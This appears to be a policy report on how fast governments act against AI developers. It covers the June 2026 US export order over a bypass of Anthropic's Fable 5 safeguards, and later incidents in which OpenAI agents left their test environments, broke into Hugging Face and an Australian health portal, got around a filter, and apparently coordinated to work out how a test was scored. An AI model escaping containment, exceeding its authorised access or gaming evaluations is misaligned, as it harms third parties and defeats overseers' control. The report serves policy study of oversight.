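| Is-informed letter | Senior Commerce official | Exports of chips, software and technology | 1 day, Anthropic, 2026 | No known defeat | Only its exports and foreign users |
| Entity List and foreign direct product rule | Committee of four or five departments, then BIS | American goods, and foreign chips made with American technology | Same day, Russia, 2022, after months of planning | Appeals court refused to suspend a listing in 2022 | Not for domestic deliveries |
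| Temporary denial order | Assistant secretary of commerce | American goods and spare parts | 42 days after the invasion of Ukraine, Aeroflot, 2022 | Few rulings | Only its exports |
| IEEPA | President, then Treasury or Commerce | Money, cloud services and goods with a foreign interest | 4 days, Russian reserves, 2022 | Tariffs struck down in 2026, power to block left intact | Only if the threat is substantially foreign |
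| Defense Production Act | President, then Commerce | Chips, perhaps cloud services | 4 days from presidential memo, masks and gloves, 2020 | Untested for a cutoff | Best available route for chips, but uncertain |
| Federal Power Act, section 202(c) | Energy secretary | Electricity supply | Same day as the request, Texas, 2021 | Untested for a cutoff | No clear power to disconnect |
| Texas grid pause | Governor, then ERCOT | New connections of 75 megawatts or more | Same day as the directive, 2026 | No ruling reported by late November 2026 | Yes, but not sites already connected |
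| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | Availability of a model in the EU | Too new to measure | None yet | Yes, but only the model's availability |
| Dutch Goods Availability Act | Minister | A company's assets, technology and decisions | 1 day after a US rule, Nexperia, 2025 | February 2026 ruling did not address the order | Yes, to keep goods available |

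## One day from report to order: the June 2026 case of Anthropic's models

The quickest American order against an AI developer took about a day. On Thursday 11 June 2026 Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary that his researchers had got past the safeguards on a model Anthropic had released two days earlier. On Friday afternoon the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a private notice that makes named exports subject to a licence. By about ten that night nobody could use the model. Specialists disagreed about what Amazon had found, so the case is a rare example of a government acting on disputed evidence about an AI system.

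### Four months of distrust

The quarrel between Anthropic and the Trump administration began over a contract. The Pentagon wanted the right to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to rule out fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. No American business had received that label before, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026).

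The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, by the congressional researchers Harris and Cho, describes their different outcomes. A judge in California blocked one designation on 26 March and permanently struck it down on 27 August, ruling that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, so the Pentagon may still remove Anthropic's products from its systems. The first ruling came 17 days after Anthropic sued, about as fast as one would expect from the earlier cases against government orders.

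Relations seemed to improve in April. Anthropic had built Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave access to only about 50 organisations, to let them repair their own systems before attackers had anything similar. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent worried about attacks on the financial system, and on 17 April he joined a White House meeting with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Bessent and Wiles met Anthropic's Amodei in sign of thaw* (2026) treated the meeting as a possible end to the feud.

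On 2 June Anthropic announced that it was adding 150 organisations. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post report that the administration had seen a list of 111, but the company then told officials that roughly 50 others already had access. Officials believed that one of these, a South Korean telecoms company, had ties to China. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* says that the White House ordered Anthropic to revoke its access days before the export order. SK Telecom denies any such ties. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pressing for emergency export controls before the June release. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and Amazon's executive chairman owns the Post, as the paper disclosed.

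### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5 went to the public, with filters that blocked requests related to hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (Freifeld and Shepardson, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* said only that officials knew the release date and did not object.

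Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 that week. Its researchers found a way of prompting the model that got some forbidden answers past the filters, and they promptly told Anthropic. Politico's *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* and Axios give different accounts of who spoke to whom after that, and when. All times are Washington time.

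| Time | Event | Conflicting accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June | Amazon's Andy Jassy mentions the flaw to White House officials, who send him to Bessent. | Sources familiar with Amazon say the call was about something else. Another source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for its opinion of the model. |
| Thursday evening and Friday morning | At least five other companies call officials with concerns. | None found. |
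| Friday 12 June, before 1 pm | Officials try to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. | An official says this took hours, starting early in the day. A person close to Anthropic says officials first asked for Amodei around noon. |
| About 1 pm | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. | This is an Anthropic source's version. The Decoder attaches the 90 minutes to the letter that followed. |
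| Afternoon | Amodei takes part in three calls with about six senior officials. | Officials say he refused to act. People close to the company say he explained why the flaw was minor. |
| 5:21 pm | The letter arrives. | Axios says about 5:30. |
| About 10 pm | Anthropic disables both models for everyone. | None. |

Some of the accounts may conflict because they count different conversations. Officials could have spent the morning talking with Anthropic's staff while they waited for Amodei, whom they accused of making himself unavailable. Anthropic says he was on the phone within 75 minutes of being asked for, according to Fortune (2026). If the ultimatum did come at one o'clock, it expired at 2:30, almost three hours before the government sent the letter.

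The letter required a licence before any foreigner could use either model, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. It did not order a shutdown, but Anthropic had no reliable way of checking its users' nationality, so it turned the models off for everyone. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter, had warned Amodei by phone that it was coming. A US official says in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* that Amodei called back after reading the letter and realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick told him this was the goal.

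### How serious was the flaw?

David Sacks, who advises the White House on AI, gave the government's version that weekend. He said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, and that Amodei had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that officials told Politico the order was a last resort after hours of asking, and that Bessent had told Amodei he was making a bad decision. Another source complained to Axios of a "lack of seriousness" at the company.

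Officials had reason to treat even a small hole in the filters as dangerous. They told Axios that no other company's model matched Mythos, so the filters were blocking abilities the public could not get anywhere else. Anthropic itself had said that models of this class were too dangerous to release without safeguards.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, says that the letter gave no details of the threat and that the company had received only verbal evidence. It describes the flaws that Fable 5 had revealed as minor and already known. Anthropic's later *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model that Anthropic tried could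 do that too, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic was testing a claim made in its own defence, but the claim is specific enough that Amazon or the government could have refuted it.

Outside specialists mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that people defending a system ask every day. On 14 June cybersecurity executives and researchers sent Lutnick an open letter asking him to lift the order. Reuters reported more than 80 signatures, and PYMNTS's *Cybersecurity Experts Ask Feds to Lift Restrictions on Mythos* reported more than 120.

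The government has published no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, Commerce's export control agency, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global. Asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it was clear the issue needed attention. Neither official said what the tests had found by Friday afternoon. Semafor reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the bypass, but could not say what the suspicion was based on, and Anthropic said the White House had never mentioned it.

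The public evidence favours Anthropic's account of what Amazon's method revealed. The officials' broader worry, that someone could find a worse bypass, is harder to dismiss. One bypass that exposes nothing new is weak evidence that a worse one exists, but Anthropic itself said in its statement that somebody will likely find a method eventually that opens up a wide range of hacking abilities. The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since Anthropic was addressing the harm from this flaw while the officials were worried about the next one.

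### Why it took only a day

Lutnick could act on his own signature, and Kessler confirmed that the letter went through no interagency review. Officials still consulted each other a good deal, since Lutnick was acting on Trump's instructions and several agencies were on the calls with Amodei. But Commerce skipped the formal step at which another department could have asked for more evidence or another week.

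If the Post's report is right, the NSA had already been arguing for controls for at least several days before Amazon called, and officials who had just discovered 50 extra names on the access list were ready to listen. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), an administration official said that some colleagues had argued for giving Anthropic another chance and now regretted it. Officials also complained that the company had failed to "honor" Trump's executive order of 2 June on voluntary testing. Anthropic released Fable 5 a week after the order, before the review process existed.

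Jassy was an unusually persuasive messenger because the company he ran stood to lose money if Anthropic did badly. He was also already talking to the White House. The same finding from an unknown researcher might have waited weeks for a response. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading developer's models, but the order covered only Anthropic's.

Most important, Lutnick signed the order while experts still disagreed about the evidence, and officials left the technical work for afterwards. Accepting a contested warning is usually the slowest stage. Skipping it can be justified when a suspension is short and costs little, but this one had no end date and was not especially cheap for a company that had just filed to sell shares to the public.

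### Eighteen days to a withdrawal

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce officials on Monday, with the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, attending. By Tuesday the talks had stalled. The company had trained a new filter against the behaviour in Amazon's report and wanted to show that the problem was solved. According to the US official who spoke to Axios, CAISI and the NSA said the changes weren't good enough. Anthropic then made more. The final version of the filter blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, by the company's figures, but also stops more harmless requests from programmers.

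On 26 June Lutnick released Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes his letter, which also let foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic use the model, and reserved his right to change the list at any time. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American institutions got access. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed, even though Mythos 5 was the version with fewer safeguards. Mythos 5 came back first because officials could name everybody who would use it.

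Lutnick withdrew the remaining restrictions on 30 June, 18 days after his first letter, and users regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists what the company had agreed to do: look for and address security risks, work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and report malicious use. Commerce can reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic breaks its promises or circumstances change. The company says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong, which, if accurate, is hard to reconcile with the original order.

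These 18 days are probably the best available measure of how long a government and a developer need to settle a technical dispute when both treat it as urgent. Anthropic had engineers in the building, a motive to concede quickly and a flaw it could reproduce on demand. If Lutnick had insisted on settling the dispute over the evidence before signing, the order would have come closer to three weeks than one day after Amazon's report, if it had come at all. The 18 days included some bargaining over Anthropic's future conduct, so the technical dispute alone may have taken less time to settle.

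### Untested legal grounds

Lutnick's letter rested on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 export control act that lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that section before. The other is a regulation that lets the department send is-informed letters when goods might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

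Several steps in the reasoning were new. Commerce had never controlled a model as such. A rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration chose not to enforce, had covered only a model's weights, the numbers that a developer could copy and ship abroad. The letter also treated answering a question over the internet as an export. BIS had said otherwise in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that are still on its website, and a pending bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would give it the power it had apparently just used. The letter also turned a rule aimed at the spies of a few countries into a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* finds nothing new in the letter's form but calls its breadth unprecedented. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Fortune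 that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House wrote to Lutnick on 18 June. In their letter, published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), they asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that the 2018 act requires for controls on emerging technology. They also asked how much time had passed between the first expression of concern to Anthropic and the order, and whether other companies' models had faced the same test.

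Anthropic, which had sued ten days after the Pentagon's designation, did not sue over this order, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, has developers in Canada who lost access overnight. It filed suit in Washington on 23 June, calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The company dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no judge examined the government's legal theory. The government can use that theory again, and a developer with less to gain from the government's goodwill might fight it. The order lasted 11 days before anybody sued and another week after that, about as long as a judge would need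 for a first ruling.

### The request to OpenAI

While Anthropic's models were offline, its main competitor, OpenAI, was preparing GPT-5.6. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the White House science office asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. A source explained that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" abilities. On 24 June Lutnick discussed the model with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman told his staff that the company would prefer not to work this way in the long run.

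The limited release began on 26 June. OpenAI announced that it had shared the partners' names with the government and expected to make the model generally available within weeks. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July the company said that everyone would have access from that Thursday, 13 days after the limited release began. When Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) described this as a green light, a White House official objected, "No such permission is required or granted".

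The official was legally correct, because the 2 June executive order rules out compulsory licensing. OpenAI's case therefore has no decision time, since the government never issued a binding order. But OpenAI made its choice two weeks after Commerce shut down Anthropic's models in an afternoon. Kessler made the connection in July, when a congressman asked how the government would get the next developer to cooperate. He answered that companies now knew that his agency had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". OpenAI had been discussing the release with officials since before the Anthropic order, so it might have agreed anyway.

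A request can therefore work faster than an order, and it gives a judge nothing to review. It is useful only against a company that wants to stay on good terms with the government.

### What kind of precedent

The decision took one day if counted from Jassy's conversation with Bessent, but that count leaves out everything that had prepared officials to believe Amazon. It took 56 days if counted from 17 April, the earliest dated meeting between Amodei and a senior official known to be worried about Mythos. That concern, however, was about an earlier model, which Anthropic was sharing with only about 50 organisations, and no one then had evidence that safeguards on a public version would fail. Counting from 2 June, when Anthropic announced the wider access that alarmed the NSA, gives ten days. This is the most reasonable of the three as a time from first warning, though it too depends on reports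 from unnamed officials. The February designation is not a suitable starting point, because that dispute was about what the military could do with the models, not whether they were safe.

The order also did much less than a supply cutoff would, because it only restricted who could use two models. Anthropic kept its chips, cloud contracts and electricity, it could keep training successors to the two models, and its other models stayed on sale. American employees could still use the restricted ones. The order worked because Anthropic had the technical means to obey it and did so within five hours. If the worry had been that the company was hiding something or had lost control of the system, a letter asking it to stop serving foreigners would have achieved very little.

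The same power also would not have reached Anthropic's suppliers inside the United States. To issue a similar order against a project's hardware there, an official would need some other statute and would probably take longer than the one day Lutnick took.

The order must have been easier to sign because it was easy to undo. Anthropic could switch the models back on in a day, and it still had all its customers on 1 July, though they were angrier. But the suspension partly hindered the checking it was supposed to allow. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the world's most capable independent testers, had been evaluating the two models and lost access along with all other foreign users, just when the US government and Anthropic were arguing about what the models could do.

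Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the episode as repeated flip-flopping over a major change in US controls on advanced AI. The less visible effect on developers' willingness to share information may matter more for the next decision. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that developers might become less open with the government about their models. Amazon's engineers were already joking that their employer had "snitched". The quick decision in June depended on a company finding a flaw in a partner's product and telling a cabinet secretary the same week. The next company in that position will know what happened to Anthropic when it decides whether to report.

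## The government response to AI agents' break-ins, July to December 2026

In June 2026 the Commerce Department took one day to force Anthropic's newest models offline over a flaw that most outside specialists thought minor. A month later OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers, and OpenAI disclosed this within ten days. The evidence was far stronger than in June, but by 1 December there was no public sign that any government had ordered OpenAI or any other developer to stop anything as a result.

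This is a censored case. The table counts from 16 July, when the victim, Hugging Face, disclosed the attack.

| Date | Official step | Days after disclosure | Effect on developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 July | Members of Congress introduce the AI Kill Switch Act | 7 | None unless it becomes law |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into OpenAI | at most 57 | Scrutiny |
| 18 September | California's governor asks state agencies for new safeguards | 64 | None yet |
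| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House accord | 75 | Voluntary promises |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission (FTC) inquiry | 76 | Scrutiny |
| 4 October | President Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | 80 | None, since it only advises |
| 16 November | Commerce restricts remote use of advanced chips | 123 | Binding, but aimed at China |
| 1 December | Still no order over the break-ins | 138 | – |

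The November rule had a different cause. Chinese developers had been renting restricted chips in data centres outside China. On 29 October the New York Times reported that American officials suspected a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, of being a Chinese intelligence asset. Commerce issued its rule 18 days later. It put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List on 23 November, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). Megaspeed says its business is lawful. Commerce had been investigating the company since 2024, according to NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026). The delay from first warning was therefore about two years, but the department was able to issue binding orders that autumn.

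### From the attack to the reports

The attack on Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, while OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking abilities. On 20 July OpenAI found that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and moved to contain them. OpenAI described "an unprecedented cyber incident" in which two models had left their test environment, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says AI Agent Hacked Startup Platform During Testing*.

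On 26 August OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research published reports on the attack. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had taken part in the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

The reports came 44 days after the attack ended. They made it hard to dispute what had happened, so the third of the five stages, accepting the warning, was largely complete by the end of August. If disputed evidence had been the only obstacle, an order should have followed in September.

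More incidents came to light in the meantime. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests going back to April. In late September OpenAI revealed that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. It also reported that an agent in training had got around a filter on 20 September and reached a chatbot on the outside internet.

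### Eighty-four days to tell Australia

On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the agent got in.

Depending on when in August OpenAI learned of the intrusion, 44 to 74 of the 84 days passed before it knew, and the other 10 to 40 passed afterwards. Better monitoring would shorten the first period, while a reporting deadline would shorten only the second. California's 2025 law on frontier AI gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but it defines these narrowly, mostly by deaths, injuries or catastrophic risk, and an intrusion like this one probably falls outside it. Even if the deadline had applied, it would have shortened Australia's 84-day delay by at most 25 days.

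The portal was accessed 23 days before the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed this immediately and reported it, officials would have had a specific warning, before the larger attack, that agents were leaving their tests.

OpenAI found out about the Hugging Face break-in much sooner, because the victim went public. Anthropic's earliest breach probably stayed out of public view for three months or more. Decision time excludes these periods. By 1 December, Australia had gone 82 days without a known order counting from 10 September, or 166 days counting from the access itself.

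### The bill that would supply the missing power

Congress reacted first. On 23 July, three days after OpenAI identified its agents, members of both parties introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, citing the Hugging Face attack. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems it deems capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

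The bill was still in committee in late November, about 18 weeks after its introduction. The quickest emergency laws of 2001 and 2008 passed in one to six weeks, but each responded to a disaster that had happened or was approaching. Unfinished bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

Passing the bill would settle which department may act and under what law. Officials would still have to argue about whether a given system is capable of catastrophic harm. A break-in at a company that hosts AI models is weak evidence of that, so a developer could accept every finding in the August reports and still contest the order.

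Other proposals focus on gathering information. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act to expand safety incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. Her Republican co-author had not signed on to the changes by the end of November. Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants mandatory reporting and government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A new House caucus plans to use its members' contacts in industry and intelligence to assess the causes of AI incidents and inform Congress's response.

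Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November elections and will take control in January. Lau and colleagues expect them to investigate AI companies' disclosure of incidents, among many other things. Some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI, to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. The same problem often arises in the executive branch when a threat falls under several departments.

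The inquiries already open moved no faster. Senator Hawley's began about eight weeks after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The FTC's inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other laboratories began before the disclosure, according to Axios, so it can't have been a response to the attack. Under its new powers over general-purpose models, the European Commission starts by requesting documents and information.

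### An accord and a task force

The White House preferred voluntary commitments to binding rules. By 14 September Trump had dismissed calls for AI guardrails, saying the only one needed was a strong and smart president. On 29 September he and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but it has no legal force.

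An executive order he signed the same day tells agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order imposes no duties on companies and has no penalties, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). The firm thinks the accord could still matter in court, because voluntary commitments can gradually shape what judges regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that did not sign. That would help someone suing after an incident, but it would not help an official who wanted to stop one.

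The Super Intelligence Force followed on 4 October. Jay Clayton leads it with the chairman of the FTC, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, according to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026). Nothing published about the Force gives it authority to issue orders. Its members could act only through their own agencies, and of these only the FTC's main work includes taking companies to court.

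Clayton's opinions make a drastic recommendation unlikely. On 30 September he rejected a pause in developing more advanced models and argued that consumer-protection and product-liability laws can deal with the harms, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Those laws are mostly used after someone has been hurt.

The government has informal influence over releases through its testing framework, which was still secret in mid-October. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) calls the framework a de facto licensing system. Testing before release would have missed the Hugging Face attack, because the agents carried it out during the developer's own test.

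The policy researcher Helen Toner had pointed to that weakness the day before the Medicare access. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (17 June 2026), she warned that unreleased models could be misused internally or leak to adversaries, and proposed assessing each company's most capable models every quarter.

### California asks how to stop a model

On 18 September Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order giving state agencies until 16 November to recommend further safeguards for the most powerful AI systems. The order itself added no requirements. Anthropic replied on 15 October and OpenAI on 20 October. The Russian technology site iXBT compares their letters in *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* ("Anthropic and OpenAI proposed different ways to stop dangerous AIs").

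Anthropic proposed letting the state's attorney general ask a court to suspend a model temporarily once an independent review had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. The suspension could cover deployment, the company's internal use or further development. Evaluators would have access to the most capable models, and a common fund run by the state would pay them so that they did not depend on the companies they judged.

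OpenAI would instead require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and to use them when a threat appears. It disliked the phrase "kill switch" because no single button works for every system. Depending on the case, the right step might be to stop training, isolate one agent, take away its access to tools or networks, or suspend a service. OpenAI also wanted to divide the duties among developers, computing suppliers and the companies that deploy models, according to what each controls.

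Anthropic's route would probably be slower than a letter from Commerce, because the review and hearing come before the order, though a suspension that a judge had already approved would be much harder to overturn. OpenAI's proposal is closer to a supply cutoff in one respect, since a cloud company would have duties of its own. But it leaves the decision to act mainly with the firms, and a developer that doesn't know what its agents are doing can't switch them off. OpenAI was in that position for a week in July and for at least six weeks after the Medicare access.

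Both companies supported wider reporting of incidents, including cases where a model gets around its safeguards or exceeds its authority.

### Why better evidence brought no order

There are four plausible reasons why the government acted no faster on a real intrusion than it had on one disputed bypass.

One is that the companies stopped some work themselves.

| Announced | Company | What it paused or delayed |
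|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI | Part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. |
| 31 August | Anthropic | Outside tests of hacking ability, and riskier training environments for several weeks |
| By 25 September | OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use involving its most capable models |
| 30 November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model, by at least six weeks |

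Officials say the June order came after Amodei refused to withdraw the model. After September, OpenAI had already done much of what an order would have demanded. But it announced its first pause in training 29 days after it had identified its agents, so self-restraint can't explain why no order came in the first month. The June order may also have encouraged the pauses, making a second order less necessary, though no official or company has said so.

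The White House's dislike of limits explains why the administration did not ask Congress for new powers. It does not explain well why the administration issued no order over the break-ins, because the same president had approved the June order and his Commerce Department restricted remote chip use in November. Both measures concerned foreigners' access to American technology. The administration seems willing to act quickly against such access but reluctant to limit what American companies build. Australia is a partial test of whether White House policy explains the lack of an order, because that policy did not bind its government. An agent had entered one of the Australian government's systems, yet it is not publicly known to have issued an order either.

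The third reason is that nobody had a legal power suited to the case. Export law covers foreign users, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face were American software running in an American company's test. Commerce could have reimposed the June restrictions on Anthropic's two models, and on 30 July Anthropic disclosed that one of them, Mythos 5, was among the models that had breached other organisations. Commerce gave no sign of bringing the restrictions back. They would have cut off foreign customers and staff without affecting the company's own tests, which had caused the harm.

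The Irish case shows how much it helps a government to have a legal power that fits the threat. In late October an AI agent belonging to the platform X began collecting personal data to train X's models. The Irish data protection regulator asked X to stop, and the company complied within weeks, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*. X knew the regulator could issue a formal order, so the regulator did not need to issue one.

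The last reason is that the danger appeared to be over. By the time the public learned of the July attack, it had ended and OpenAI was containing the agents. In June, however, anyone could use Fable 5 while officials argued about it, so each hour of delay seemed to carry a risk. Under the decision rule for waiting, containment can justify waiting even when nobody doubts the evidence, because it lowers the chance that a real threat becomes unstoppable in the next week. An order to cut off supplies depends on what a system might do next, and a break-in is strong proof only of what it has already done.

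This explains July and August best. It fits less well after 20 September, when an agent escaped again despite the new controls. By then OpenAI's broader pause had removed most of the urgency, and officials lacked a suitable legal power, which would have made an order difficult anyway. The second Boeing 737 MAX crash persuaded the FAA partly because 157 more people had died. There were no reports of deaths or injuries from the agents' break-ins, so a repeat put much less pressure on officials.

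### What the companies said in November

The leaders of both companies published statements on 30 November. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposed principles for a federal law. In June he had asked for a government power to block dangerous deployments, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). He now wanted to slow development by "blocking the training or deployment" of models that reach set capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The addition of training matters because the summer's break-ins happened before the models were released. A regulatory agency would set the thresholds, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

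Amodei still called a general halt "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He proposed compulsory waits instead. A developer could not use a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days, and the agency could extend that period. In June the government and Anthropic took 18 days to settle a technical dispute, so a wait this long would allow time to settle several without an emergency order. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary version that lasts only 14 days. Neither version would prevent a break-in during testing, because both restrict research on future models and exempt safety work.

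The company also delayed the start of training its next model by six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this. The company has moved dozens of engineers from improving the models' abilities to safety and security, and is moving more than 100 other employees. Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He may extend the delay if he isn't satisfied in January. METR had recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress on such tasks in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks then.

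Sam Altman and Greg Brockman answered a few hours later in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They propose a flexible limit on how much more capable than people AI systems may become. A developer would have to show that it could manage the risks at one level before moving to the next, starting by showing that humans can see and understand what a model is doing. They say that OpenAI's September pause came at "a real competitive cost", and they want shared limits so that a cautious company does not fall behind. They do not say what role governments should have or what would happen to a company that broke the rules, although on 9 September OpenAI had called for mandatory national regulation.

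Critics object to the two positions for different reasons. The blogger Mowshowitz (*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, 2026) agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws and that companies should stay liable for the harm they cause, but thinks Anthropic's own standard of caution is badly inadequate. Others suspect a market leader of writing rules to hold back its competitors. In October, a draft bill leaked that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress, and one of the company's lobbyists promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal law would override state laws.

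Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* raises the most important objection for a government deciding whether to rely on a voluntary pause. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see when training starts. The company had already told investors on 26 October that it had delayed the work by more than a month. The piece accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk, but points out that Anthropic alone decides when the pause ends. Under Amodei's proposed law, independent evaluators inside each developer would have the same access as employees and could check the date.

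## How to estimate the delay, with worked numbers

By 1 December 2026, the US government had gone 138 days without issuing an order over the break-in at Hugging Face. It had taken one day to issue an order over Anthropic's models in June, and 916 days to cut Huawei off from foreign-made chips. An estimate of the delay has to measure such cases on the same scale, include those with no order yet, and allow for the chance that an order never comes.

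The arithmetic needs only multiplication and a square root. The delays come from historical cases, although several of the starting dates are debatable. The stage lengths and the chances that no order is given are illustrative, and anyone with better figures should use those instead.

### Name the order and the starting point

Taiwan barred residents of Wuhan 23 days after the first notice about COVID-19, but it never ordered its own population to stay at home in 2020. Its delay was therefore either 23 days or at least 366, depending on which order counts as the drastic measure. Someone who decides that after seeing the dates can pick the delay that suits their argument.

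One could measure the delay for an AI project from the day an official who can act receives a specific warning about it to the day a binding order reaches at least one of its main suppliers. An estimate of when the project would run out of chips has to cover all its suppliers. In the Huawei case, the first partial order took 457 days and the full one took twice as long.

While the evidence is still in dispute, the count should start at the first warning, not at a trigger event.

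### The cases in one table

The table runs to 1 December 2026, and a plus sign marks a case with no order by the end of observation. It leaves out new statutes, treaties and emergency loans, as well as the 2025 letters on chip-design software, which were bargaining tools in a trade dispute.

| Order | Days from first warning | Days from trigger event | In the sample of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| US restricts Anthropic's models | 10 | 1 | yes |
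| Italy blocks DeepSeek | at most 10 | 2 | |
| US bars most travellers from China | 31 | 1 | |
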